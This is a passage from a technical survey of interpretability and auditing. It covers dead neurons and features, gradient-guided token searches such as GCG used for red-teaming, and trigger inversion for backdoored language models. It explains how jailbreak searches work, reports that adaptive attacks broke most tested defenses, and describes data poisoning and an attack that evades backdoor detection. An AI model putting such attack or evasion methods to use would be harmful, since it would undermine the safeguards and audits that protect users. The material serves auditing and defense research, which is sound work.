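Gated layers can also have dead neurons. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. About 99.8% of these were dead on all four datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead.

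They attribute neuron death to Muon rebalancing the update to a whole weight matrix but not each neuron's share of it. A neuron with small gradients gets small updates and contributes less, so it keeps getting small gradients. The Aurora optimizer makes the updates equally large for every neuron in these layers, and it prevented neuron death in all of their training runs.

The neurons in these counts may still fire on some inputs. Dewulf and colleagues required a neuron's root-mean-square activation to be below 5% of its layer's median and its values on a gradient-based measure to be very small. A neuron that fires on one token in a million, at ten times the median strength, would meet the activation criterion because its root-mean-square activation would be 1% of the median. Dewulf and colleagues describe their results on these released models as preliminary.

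### How a sparse autoencoder feature dies

A sparse autoencoder has its own units, called features, which researchers train after the language model is finished. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For an activation vector x, an encoder computes the strength of each feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions dᵢ to rebuild x:

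fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty makes the autoencoder reconstruct each activation from few features. In Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders, on average, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on each token.

Like any dead unit, a feature that is off on all the training data gets no gradient for its incoming weights. It gets none for its direction dᵢ either, because that gradient is multiplied by fᵢ, which is zero. The feature can revive only if something else changes, such as a bias that all the features share.

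TopK autoencoders keep only the k features with the highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero. A feature with positive scores can still die if it never ranks in the top k.

According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the sparsity penalty often leaves features dead before they learn a useful direction. The problem tends to grow with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. They found that about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million.

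Other features are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to activations whose average μ is large compared with their variation σ from token to token. A feature that points away from the average gets a negative score on every input. With γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, they estimate the share that ReLU silences at the start as

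Φ(−C / γ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and C depends on how many samples the researcher checks. For 100,000 samples C is 4.26, so at γ = 8 the formula gives 30% dead. For 10 million samples C is about 5.2 and the share falls to 26%, although the autoencoder is the same. The larger sample contains activations extreme enough to switch some of the "dead" features on.

### Reviving dead features

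The oldest remedy is resampling, which periodically gives dead features new weights based on examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Very large autoencoders could still have more than half their features dead, Anthropic reported in January 2024, and it proposed ghost grads instead:

1. Find the features that have not fired for 2 million tokens.
2. Run the autoencoder with only those features, replacing ReLU with an exponential function, which has a positive slope everywhere.
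3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the current reconstruction error.
4. Add a loss for the difference between this output and the reconstruction error.

Ghost grads left few dead features, often none, but roughly doubled the computation. A month later, Anthropic said they had made little difference on larger models. By April, Anthropic had changed the penalty and the initial weights, which left less than 1% of features dead and made both methods unnecessary. But Templeton and colleagues used the April recipe for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 65% of the features in their 34-million-feature autoencoder were dead, which suggests that the recipe did not prevent dead features at larger scales.

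In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK autoencoders with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. This loss trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct what the live features missed, so the dead features receive a gradient. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature initially responds to the direction it writes. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 activations, had 7% dead features at the end of training.

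AuxK still applies a ReLU to the dead features, so, as Simon and colleagues point out, a feature with only negative scores gets no gradient from it. AuxK helps features that miss the top k and keeps their scores from falling below zero. But in the worst cases the researchers tested, mostly protein and vision models, at least 75% of features stayed dead even with AuxK. For every language model they tried, they could train an autoencoder with no dead features.

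Their own remedy is to set the shared bias to the center of the activations before training, which removes the constant offset. On ESM3, a protein model, an autoencoder with this change captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts using 2,048 features, while one without it captured 73 using 8,192.

Two other recent methods change how the autoencoder learns. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) scores features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the weights so that features don't become permanently inactive.

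| Model | Change | Dead before | Dead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family | AuxK and matched initial weights | Up to 90% | 7% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | AuxK | About 75% | About 25% |
| ESM3, layer 24 | Centered activations | About 75% | Near 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | Cosine scores | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | Cosine scores | 78.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, three layers | Cosine scores | 54–69% | 0–0.1% |
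| Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B | Aligned training | About 20% | Near 0% |

The 90% in the top row comes from tests without any remedy for dead features, not from the 16-million-feature autoencoder. The cosine comparisons were run without the auxiliary loss. When it was used, both kinds of encoder had almost no dead features.

### Learning the threshold

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature a threshold θ, sets scores below θ to zero, and leaves scores above it unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't push strong activations down. As explained in the opening section, the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero on a typical example, so training uses a straight-through estimator to supply a nonzero substitute.

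*Jumping Ahead* gives the threshold θ a gradient only when a score falls within a window of width ε around θ. For those examples, the threshold rises if the fixed penalty λ for using the feature is larger than the improvement in reconstruction that the feature provides. The window was only 0.001 wide, on activations normalized to length 1. Widening it makes the gradient estimate less noisy but more biased.

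A feature whose scores always stay below the window gets no gradient from this estimator either. Even so, JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B had few dead features without resampling. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) added a small penalty whenever a feature fails to fire, which gives inactive features a gradient that can help revive them. Anthropic found this extremely helpful but published no death rates. It also initialized the biases so that every feature would start out firing at a chosen rate.

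Published rates of dead features depend on what counts as dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that a feature active on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs may count. *Jumping Ahead* used a threshold of one in 10 million. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would be dead by the first standard but not by the second, since it would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that many features it counted as dead did fire occasionally.

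Reviving dead features also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is complete. The auxiliary losses train these features to reconstruct the training data, so a dictionary with no dead features can still lack a feature for something that the data rarely or never contains.

### Experts that did not run

Mixture-of-experts models create the same gap on a larger scale. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and runs only the few highest-scoring ones for each token. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes a version in which the k selected experts get weights that add up to 1 and every other expert gets a weight of exactly zero.

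Suppose the router gives three experts scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 before the softmax, and k is 2. The third expert doesn't run, and its parameters get no gradient from this token. If its score rose by slightly more than 0.1, it would replace the second expert and receive a weight of 0.27. Attribution on the original run can't show what the third expert would contribute, because the model never computed its output.

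Whether the router learns from the choice depends on how the experts' outputs are weighted. If k is 1 and the selected weights must add up to 1, the chosen expert always gets a weight of 1, so the router gets no gradient. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to multiply an expert's output by the probability of choosing it. If that probability comes from a softmax over all the experts, an unselected expert's score also gets a gradient. But this gradient depends on the outputs of the experts that ran, so it doesn't show what the unselected expert would have output.

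Straight-through versions treat the top-k choice as an identity function on the backward pass, which lets gradients reach every expert's routing weight, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) explains. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes one such method, DenseMixer, which uses every expert's output in its gradient and leaves the routing unchanged at inference. This requires running all the experts during training, which loses much of the computation that routing was meant to save. An auditor can also force the router to choose a particular expert and rerun the model, but with many experts in many layers, testing combinations quickly becomes impractical.

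### Zero attribution in an audit

Dead neurons and dead features matter to an audit for different reasons. A neuron is part of the language model, so one that is inactive during the audit could still produce harmful behavior later. A dictionary feature is part of a tool for reading the model, so a dead one doesn't change what the model does. The risk is that the model represents something that no working feature in the dictionary captures.

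The part an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can be large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Some researchers include the reconstruction error as an extra component when they trace a computation. According to Anthropic's summary of one such method, by Marks and colleagues, including the error makes the account complete, but the error is hard to interpret. An auditor could therefore learn that something outside the dictionary mattered, but not what it was.

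A gradient can be misleadingly zero even for a feature that often fires. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features (k = 2), and three features score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.39. If an intervention lowers the middle score by 0.02, that feature's output falls from 0.40 to 0 and the third feature's rises from 0 to 0.39. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to predict how features in one layer affect those in the next, would predict a change of −0.02 for the middle feature and no change for the third.

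Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders. Li's remedy is to predict every feature's new score, including those of unselected features, and apply the top-k rule again. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in predicted feature strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

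But the corrected features were worse than the original graph at predicting how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change. The features that entered and left the selection implied a larger change than the model made, so much of the jump came from the autoencoder's selection rule. Exact reruns were also faster for the numbers of interventions Li timed.

### Activating silent units on purpose

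Forced activation sets a silent unit to a positive value and reruns the model. For a neuron, this shows what its output weights would do if it fired. The gradient with respect to the neuron's activation gives a quick estimate of this effect, since it can be nonzero even when the neuron is off. Voita and colleagues compared neurons' output weights with the vocabulary to see which tokens they promote or suppress. They applied this to live neurons that detect particular tokens, but the method doesn't require a neuron to fire.

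A tester who forces a dead unit to activate has to guess a realistic activation strength, because there are no recorded activations to copy. The test also doesn't show whether any input could produce that strength, or which other neurons would fire with it. The result may be meaningless for a dead dictionary feature. Anthropic noted that in one early autoencoder, the directions of features that almost never fired were indistinguishable from random ones.

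Running the model on more data finds real activations, but slowly. If a neuron stays silent for 20 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is still 150 times per billion tokens. Lowering that bound to once per billion requires the neuron to stay silent for 3 billion tokens. New kinds of ordinary text may not help much either, because few of Rnj-1's dead neurons were active on any of the four datasets.

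A more targeted approach is to search for an input that makes the unit fire. The search should maximize the score before the ReLU, top-k rule or threshold, because that score often has a useful gradient even when the output is zero. In the opening section's dead-unit example, ReLU(x − 3), the score x − 3 has a slope of 1 everywhere. The same method works for an expert's routing score. Other flat units earlier in the network can still block the gradient, and the search must produce actual tokens, which the next section covers. If the search fails, the unit may still respond to an input that wasn't tried. The method also requires choosing a unit to activate, so it can't be used to search for a concept that the dictionary lacks.

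## Searching over text with token gradients

A search for text that makes a silent unit fire has to end with real tokens, as does red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Because text changes by whole tokens, many of these searches use the gradient only to guess which tokens are worth trying.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Software can represent a token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's entry and a 0 in the entry for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that this multiplication has a derivative, unlike looking up the embedding by its index. A backward pass therefore gives a derivative for every vocabulary token at every position.

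Those numbers rank the possible replacements. Let F be the score that the search wants to raise, and g the gradient of F with respect to the embedding at one position. If e is the current token's embedding and e′ is the replacement's, the estimated gain from the swap is

(e′ − e) · g

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of Gemma 2's, a ten-token prompt has roughly 2.56 million possible single-token swaps. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every swap. Testing each one directly would take about 2.56 million forward passes.

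This is the first-order estimate from the opening section, with the added difficulty that the searcher can't make the step smaller, because the distance to the next token is fixed. The model may curve sharply over that distance. Suppose embeddings have two entries, u and v, the current token sits at (0, 0), and F = u − u² + 0.1v + 3v². The gradient there is (1, 0.1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
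|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| C | (0, 1) | +0.1 | +3.1 |

The estimates put the three tokens in exactly the reverse of their true order.

Some searches also have a gradient of exactly zero. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) searches for a prompt and the model's output together. Changing an output token changes which of the model's predicted probabilities counts toward the score, but that choice is a table lookup and contributes nothing to the gradient. The paper's method, ARCA, computes this part exactly and uses gradients only for the rest. It also averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. A first-order estimate gets worse farther from the token where the gradient was taken, so an average may describe the whole vocabulary better than the gradient at one token.

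*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a model handles abnormally, considers only replacements whose embeddings are close to the current token's, where the gradient-based estimate is most accurate. The drawback is that it can reach a useful token far away only through a series of nearby ones.

### Greedy coordinate search

The earliest method of this kind, HotFlip, simply made the swap with the best estimate. Later methods check the estimates before accepting a swap. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps:

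1. Run one backward pass to score every replacement at every position.
2. Keep a shortlist of the best-scoring tokens for each position.
3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the best actual score.

In the example above, a shortlist of two would contain A and B. The forward passes would show that A lowers the score, so the search would choose B without ever testing C, the best token. Attribution patching has the same weakness when researchers use it as a filter.

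GCG works with any differentiable score computed from a model. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), for example, uses it to reconstruct the prompt behind a generated picture. The score is the similarity between the embeddings of the picture and the prompt, and the search runs for 3,000 steps.

Most of GCG's computation goes into testing candidate prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes for each prompt it optimizes, or 512 tested candidates for every gradient.

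### Searches that rely less on gradients

Beam search, which uses no gradients, keeps a set of short texts, extends each one with several likely next tokens sampled from the model, scores the extended texts, and keeps the best. A single forward pass gives both a text's score and the probabilities for its next token. BEAST, the version Cardoso and colleagues tested, kept 128 texts and tried 32 extensions of each, for ten rounds.

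BEAST only appends, so it can't go back and improve an earlier word. When the score is a feature's activation at the last position and the feature fires on one particular word, the search tends to repeat that word, even though a better choice of the words before it might have raised the activation further.

A search can also sample replacements from the model's predictions. It picks a position, computes which tokens the model predicts are likely there given the preceding text, and tests some of them. This takes no backward pass and tends to produce more natural text, but it rarely tries a token to which the model assigns low probability, even when that token would raise the score.

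Evolutionary prompt optimization, or EPO, combines these kinds of swap with a population of prompts. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced it because prompts chosen only for a high score turn into gibberish. Each prompt in the population maximizes

score − λ · (average surprise per token)

where the surprise is how improbable the model finds each token, and λ differs from one member to the next. At every step the method generates mutated prompts and keeps the best one for each λ. A user ends up with a range of prompts, from natural ones that activate the target weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly. The method also restarts periodically from a single retained prompt. Results drop at first, but within about ten steps they are typically better than before the restart.

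All single-token searches have trouble when a score depends on several tokens together. Suppose a feature fires only on the phrase "hot dog" and the prompt contains neither word. Adding either word alone leaves the activation at zero, so no single-token swap looks better than any other. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second language model to rewrite several tokens at once. Every 15 steps, one variant of the method freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a random selection of the others, and has the second model fill in the rest. On 205 sparse autoencoder features, this variant found a higher activation than ordinary EPO for 60% and a lower one for 37%.

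### Feature visualization with ADAPT

Feature visualization means constructing an input that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. It is a good test of text search because the result is easy to measure and can be compared with activations on a large dataset. Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 sparse autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The features varied in how common they were, how many words they responded to, and whether they fired on one token or across a whole passage. For each feature, they divided the activation a method achieved by the feature's highest activation in a collection of ordinary text.

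Their own method, ADAPT, grew out of problems they had seen with GCG:

1. Three separate beam searches produce the starting texts. They can insert tokens in the middle as well as append them.
2. At each of 25 steps, the method proposes either gradient-ranked swaps or swaps sampled from the model's predictions, with equal probability.
3. It runs the model on all the candidates and ranks them by activation, minus a penalty for unnatural text that grows during the run.
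4. It reserves places for the best prompts from each of the three groups, so that near-copies of one prompt can't take over.

For each pair of methods, the table gives the share of features for which Cardoso and colleagues found a higher activation with the first method than with the second.

| First method | Second method | First method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Beam search | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
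| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | Beam search | 56.4% |
| Beam search | EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different features, which helps explain why a combination of them did well across all layers.

Each of these small searches took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. GCG ran for 50 steps with batches of 32 candidates, instead of its usual 500 steps and 512 candidates, though it worked on six prompts in parallel. It might have closed some of the gap with its usual settings.

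EPO's poor result depends on what counts as success. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, so EPO got no credit for producing natural text. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts whose average surprise fell in a range typical of human writing. Under that rule, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features, mainly because most of GCG's prompts were too garbled to qualify. Graham and colleagues argue that natural prompts are more likely to occur in deployment and reveal more about what a feature represents.

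Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty is needed for interpretability. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. GCG's prompts scored about the same with and without the penalty, and their ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). The penalty also did not help GCG escape poor solutions, and strong penalties lowered the activations it reached.

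### How well gradient rank predicts improvement

For 50 of the features, Cardoso and colleagues replayed the most and least successful of GCG's six runs to find out whether the gradient was leading GCG to good swaps. During the replays, they tested 64 swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores and 64 from the model's own predictions, and recorded which ones raised the activation.

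Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranked candidates, so a token near rank 1,000 was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. But the top ranks contained a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the occasional large gain is more likely to come from there.

The even spread covers only the top 1,024 tokens, about 0.4% of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the better-ranked tokens. So the gradient can narrow down the candidates, but it is much worse at ranking those that remain.

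Even as a way to narrow the candidates, the gradient misses some helpful swaps. Many of the helpful swaps found using the model's own predictions had mediocre gradient scores, and some ranked near the bottom. These lowest-ranked swaps were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient seems to systematically score too low. A larger batch would not include them, because GCG draws its batch from the shortlist.

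The outcome also depended on chance. On 50 mostly difficult features, runs that started from the same prompt ended with activations that typically differed by 20% of the dataset's maximum. Starting from model-written text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A low activation from a single run may therefore only mean that the search missed text with a higher activation.

### Soft tokens and the rounding gap

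A relaxed text search optimizes soft tokens, which are arbitrary vectors in embedding space or weighted blends of real embeddings. Ordinary gradient descent works on these, but the search has to round them to real tokens at the end.

The discrete example in the opening section shows how rounding can erase all the improvement a search has found. The score is e − e², with one token at e = 0 and another at e = 2. The best blend puts 75% of the weight on the first token and 25% on the second, which gives e = 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Rounding to the token with more weight returns the search to its starting point, where e = 0 and the score is 0.

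*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), which chooses tokens that encode images, points out that a relaxed objective need not have its optimum at a real token. In a simple linear test where blends of tokens decode well, the rounded answer was up to 1.31 decibels worse than the exact optimum, measured on the part of the error that comes from using discrete codes. The blends come from a softmax with an adjustable temperature. Lowering the temperature alone doesn't move the optimum to a real token, because rescaling the scores can produce the same blends at any fixed temperature.

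The gap can be very large in language models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for 20-token suffixes that would make a model answer in German. Akar optimized the suffixes to reproduce the activations that result from adding a steering vector, a vector that changes the model's behavior, rather than to produce German answers directly. On Gemma 2 2B, soft tokens produced German answers to 97% of 30 test prompts, and a discrete search based on GCG produced them for 53%. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, none of the answers were in German.

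Soft tokens do not always outperform discrete ones, though. On another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, soft tokens succeeded on 93% of prompts and the discrete search on 80%. When Akar doubled the strength of the steering vector, the discrete search rose to 97%, while soft tokens fell to 70% because the model often returned an empty answer. Akar suggests that the soft tokens had pushed the activations to extreme values.

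A method called PEZ rounds throughout the search instead of only at the end. It stores continuous vectors, replaces them with the nearest real tokens for each run of the model, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the stored vectors. This is the straight-through estimator again, applied to a prompt. The model runs only on real tokens, but the gradient still describes small moves away from them, and a stored vector may need many updates before its nearest token changes.

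### When gradients are worth computing

In one setting, a gradient-guided search was both exact and fast. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested how well several methods could recover prompts from the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, using 100 prompts of 20 tokens each.

| Method | Tokens recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 seconds |
| Testing tokens in random order | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
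| Testing tokens in an order guided by gradients | 100% | 28 seconds |

The two successful methods work from left to right. The activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, the method can try candidates for the next token one at a time until the activation matches. Gradients only determine the order in which candidates are tried. A poor ordering makes the search slower but can't make the answer wrong, because every token remains available and the check is exact. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method tested an average of about 270 tokens per position, or 0.21% of the model's vocabulary of about 128,000.

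Red-teaming lacks most of these advantages. Usually nobody knows what the right tokens are, several may have to change together, and no partial result confirms that the search is getting closer. GCG also discards most of the vocabulary at each step instead of leaving those tokens to be tested later.

Still, gradients often find things that prompting misses. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of the features and examples of text that activated them strongly, then asked it to write more such text. EPO got no such hints, but within the fluency limits it activated 97.3% of features more strongly than GPT-4o did, and 95.1% more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus. Some of EPO's prompts showed that a feature's published description was misleading, including the description of a feature that fires mostly on the number 1.

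Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights and enough memory to store the activations for a backward pass. In EPO, the backward pass dominated both running time and memory. In GCG's default setup, it accounts for little of the compute, because a backward pass usually takes only about as much compute as two forward passes and each one is followed by 512 tests. Dropping the gradient there would save little and make the candidates worse.

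In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) avoid both kinds of pass during the search. They sample from a model once to learn what kinds of sequence it predicts, then use those samples to work out which prompt would shift its predictions toward a chosen behavior. They tested this on toy transformers trained on simple random processes, where the necessary theory is exact or nearly so. The method clearly beat GCG on some tasks but matched or lost to it on others. It has not yet been adapted to models trained on ordinary language.

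### What a failed red-teaming search means

Anyone can confirm that a prompt is harmful by running it, but when a search finds no harmful prompt, either none exists or the search was too weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) separated these two explanations by testing searches on problems with known answers.

A brute-force search found harmless text that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely word, with a probability of about one in a million. Each test was built from such a case, so it had at least one solution. Two gradient-based searches then tried the same tests. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and GBDA, which uses a relaxation, solved 3.1%. Allowing ten times as many tokens raised these figures to only 30.6% and 9.5%.

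Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that some prompt makes a model produce a particular behavior. If a search would find such a prompt 11% of the time when one exists, a failed search lowers the auditor's estimate only to 47%. A search that would find it 90% of the time would lower the estimate to 9%. Ten failed runs of the weaker search would lower it to 24% if the runs were independent, but if the gradient systematically underestimates a prompt's effect, all ten runs are likely to miss it.

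Neither of these two searches had succeeded more than 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language. This seemed to suggest that safety training worked, but Carlini and colleagues did not conclude that the model was robust. They conjectured that a better search would break models like it. They also found that attacks using images succeeded every time on the open vision-language models they tested. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an image attack can follow the gradient without choosing tokens.

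GCG appeared the following month. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) note in *TROPT* that it differed only subtly from an earlier algorithm, yet became a landmark demonstration of how brittle safety training was. The models had not changed, so the earlier searches had failed because they were weak.

More recent defenses have repeated the pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defenses against harmful requests and hidden instructions. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the rate exceeded 90% for most of them when the searches were adapted to each defense and given a generous budget. Participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants succeeded in every scenario, including ones where a fixed set of known attacks had failed completely.

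Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based text attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, such as reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testing. Against one defense, though, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, nearly as often as reinforcement learning (98%).

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers for automated search, giving each the same amount of computation, and found that some rarely used ones outperformed the usual defaults. A developer who tests a model only with a default search could therefore get a reassuring result even though another published method would have found a failure.

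Red-teaming scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, the rate was 47%. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 42% to 58%.

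The final scoring can also be unstable. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner complained that an automated judge could give different scores for the same prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats a safety score as evidence about a model under a particular test protocol. For a gradient search, that protocol includes the optimizer, its budget, the number of restarts and, if measured, the share of known answers the search can find.

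## Finding the trigger of a backdoored language model

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding a small number of poisoned examples to a model's training data. A defender who suspects a backdoor needs to find a prompt that contains the trigger, whereas red-teaming succeeds if it finds any prompt that makes the model misbehave.

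Trigger inversion starts from the finished model and searches for the trigger. The defender chooses a suspected misbehavior, such as labeling negative reviews as positive, and looks for a short text that causes it when added to many different inputs. Finding such a text is evidence of tampering and gives the defender a phrase to block or train against.

### A three-token trigger

Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are then 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. A computer that tested a million per second would need about four years to try them all.

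If the behavior changes only when all three tokens match, a wrong guess barely helps in finding the trigger. Each guess has 149,997 neighbors that differ from it by one token, and all of them produce normal behavior unless the guess already has exactly two tokens right, which is true of only about one phrase in 830 million. Testing all the neighbors of random guesses therefore takes about as many tests as trying phrases at random. Token gradients don't help either, because the model's output near a wrong phrase doesn't depend on how close that phrase is to the trigger.

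The search is much easier if each correct token makes the misbehavior a little more likely, whatever the other two are. The defender can then scan the three positions separately, which takes 150,000 tests. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length can instead build it up by scoring every token alone, keeping the best 20, inserting every token at every possible place in each of those, and repeating. Reaching three tokens this way takes about 5 million tests.

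Triggers planted by researchers often have partial effects. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, poisoned five copies of FLAN-T5, a small Google model, so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made it label negative reviews as positive. When searching for the trigger, they first excluded words that the original model already associated strongly with either label. Among the remaining tokens, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five models. The pair "Tell seriously" ranked in the top eight in three of them. In one model, the full phrase ranked first, followed by "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behavior.

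This is probably because the poisoned examples always contain the whole trigger phrase, so the model is never taught that part of it is not enough. An attacker can add examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal answer, which brings the model closer to responding only to the whole trigger.

### The TrojAI program

The largest test of trigger inversion was TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organizers ran them on hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew larger.

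The results cover 17 rounds. The scores below are AUCs, where an AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Sentiment, named entities and question answering | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
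| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

A detector can have a high AUC without finding the trigger. PICCOLO, which won two of the text rounds, finds words likely to be part of the trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact phrase. In reinforcement learning, the winning method compared gradients on ordinary inputs and didn't reconstruct a trigger.

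BAIT, which had one of the two perfect scores on language models, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger will often complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each vocabulary token to a set of clean prompts and checks whether the model continues them all with the same text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it has to try 50,000 starting tokens instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triggers. In the developers' tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five searches that optimized the trigger and the output together, including GCG and PEZ from the previous section, averaged 0.61. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) attributes such failures to severe oscillations during the joint optimization.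 It also reports that BAIT produces both false positives and false negatives on models that write code, because code is so structured.

According to Reese and colleagues, inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. It also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same output or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. Shortcuts that clean models learn from ordinary training data can act as "natural" triggers and cause false alarms.

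One team in the program investigated why gradient-based inversion works. It found that a poisoned model's output often changes slowly around inputs that contain the trigger, so approximate triggers also work and the search doesn't have to find the exact one. The team then built an attack that altered this rate of change and evaded gradient-based detection without weakening the backdoor.

Despite the perfect scores in the language-model round, the final report describes backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. The poisoned models in that round had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as outputs. Reese and colleagues are more concerned about triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which a search over short phrases is not designed to find.

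### Discrete and continuous searches

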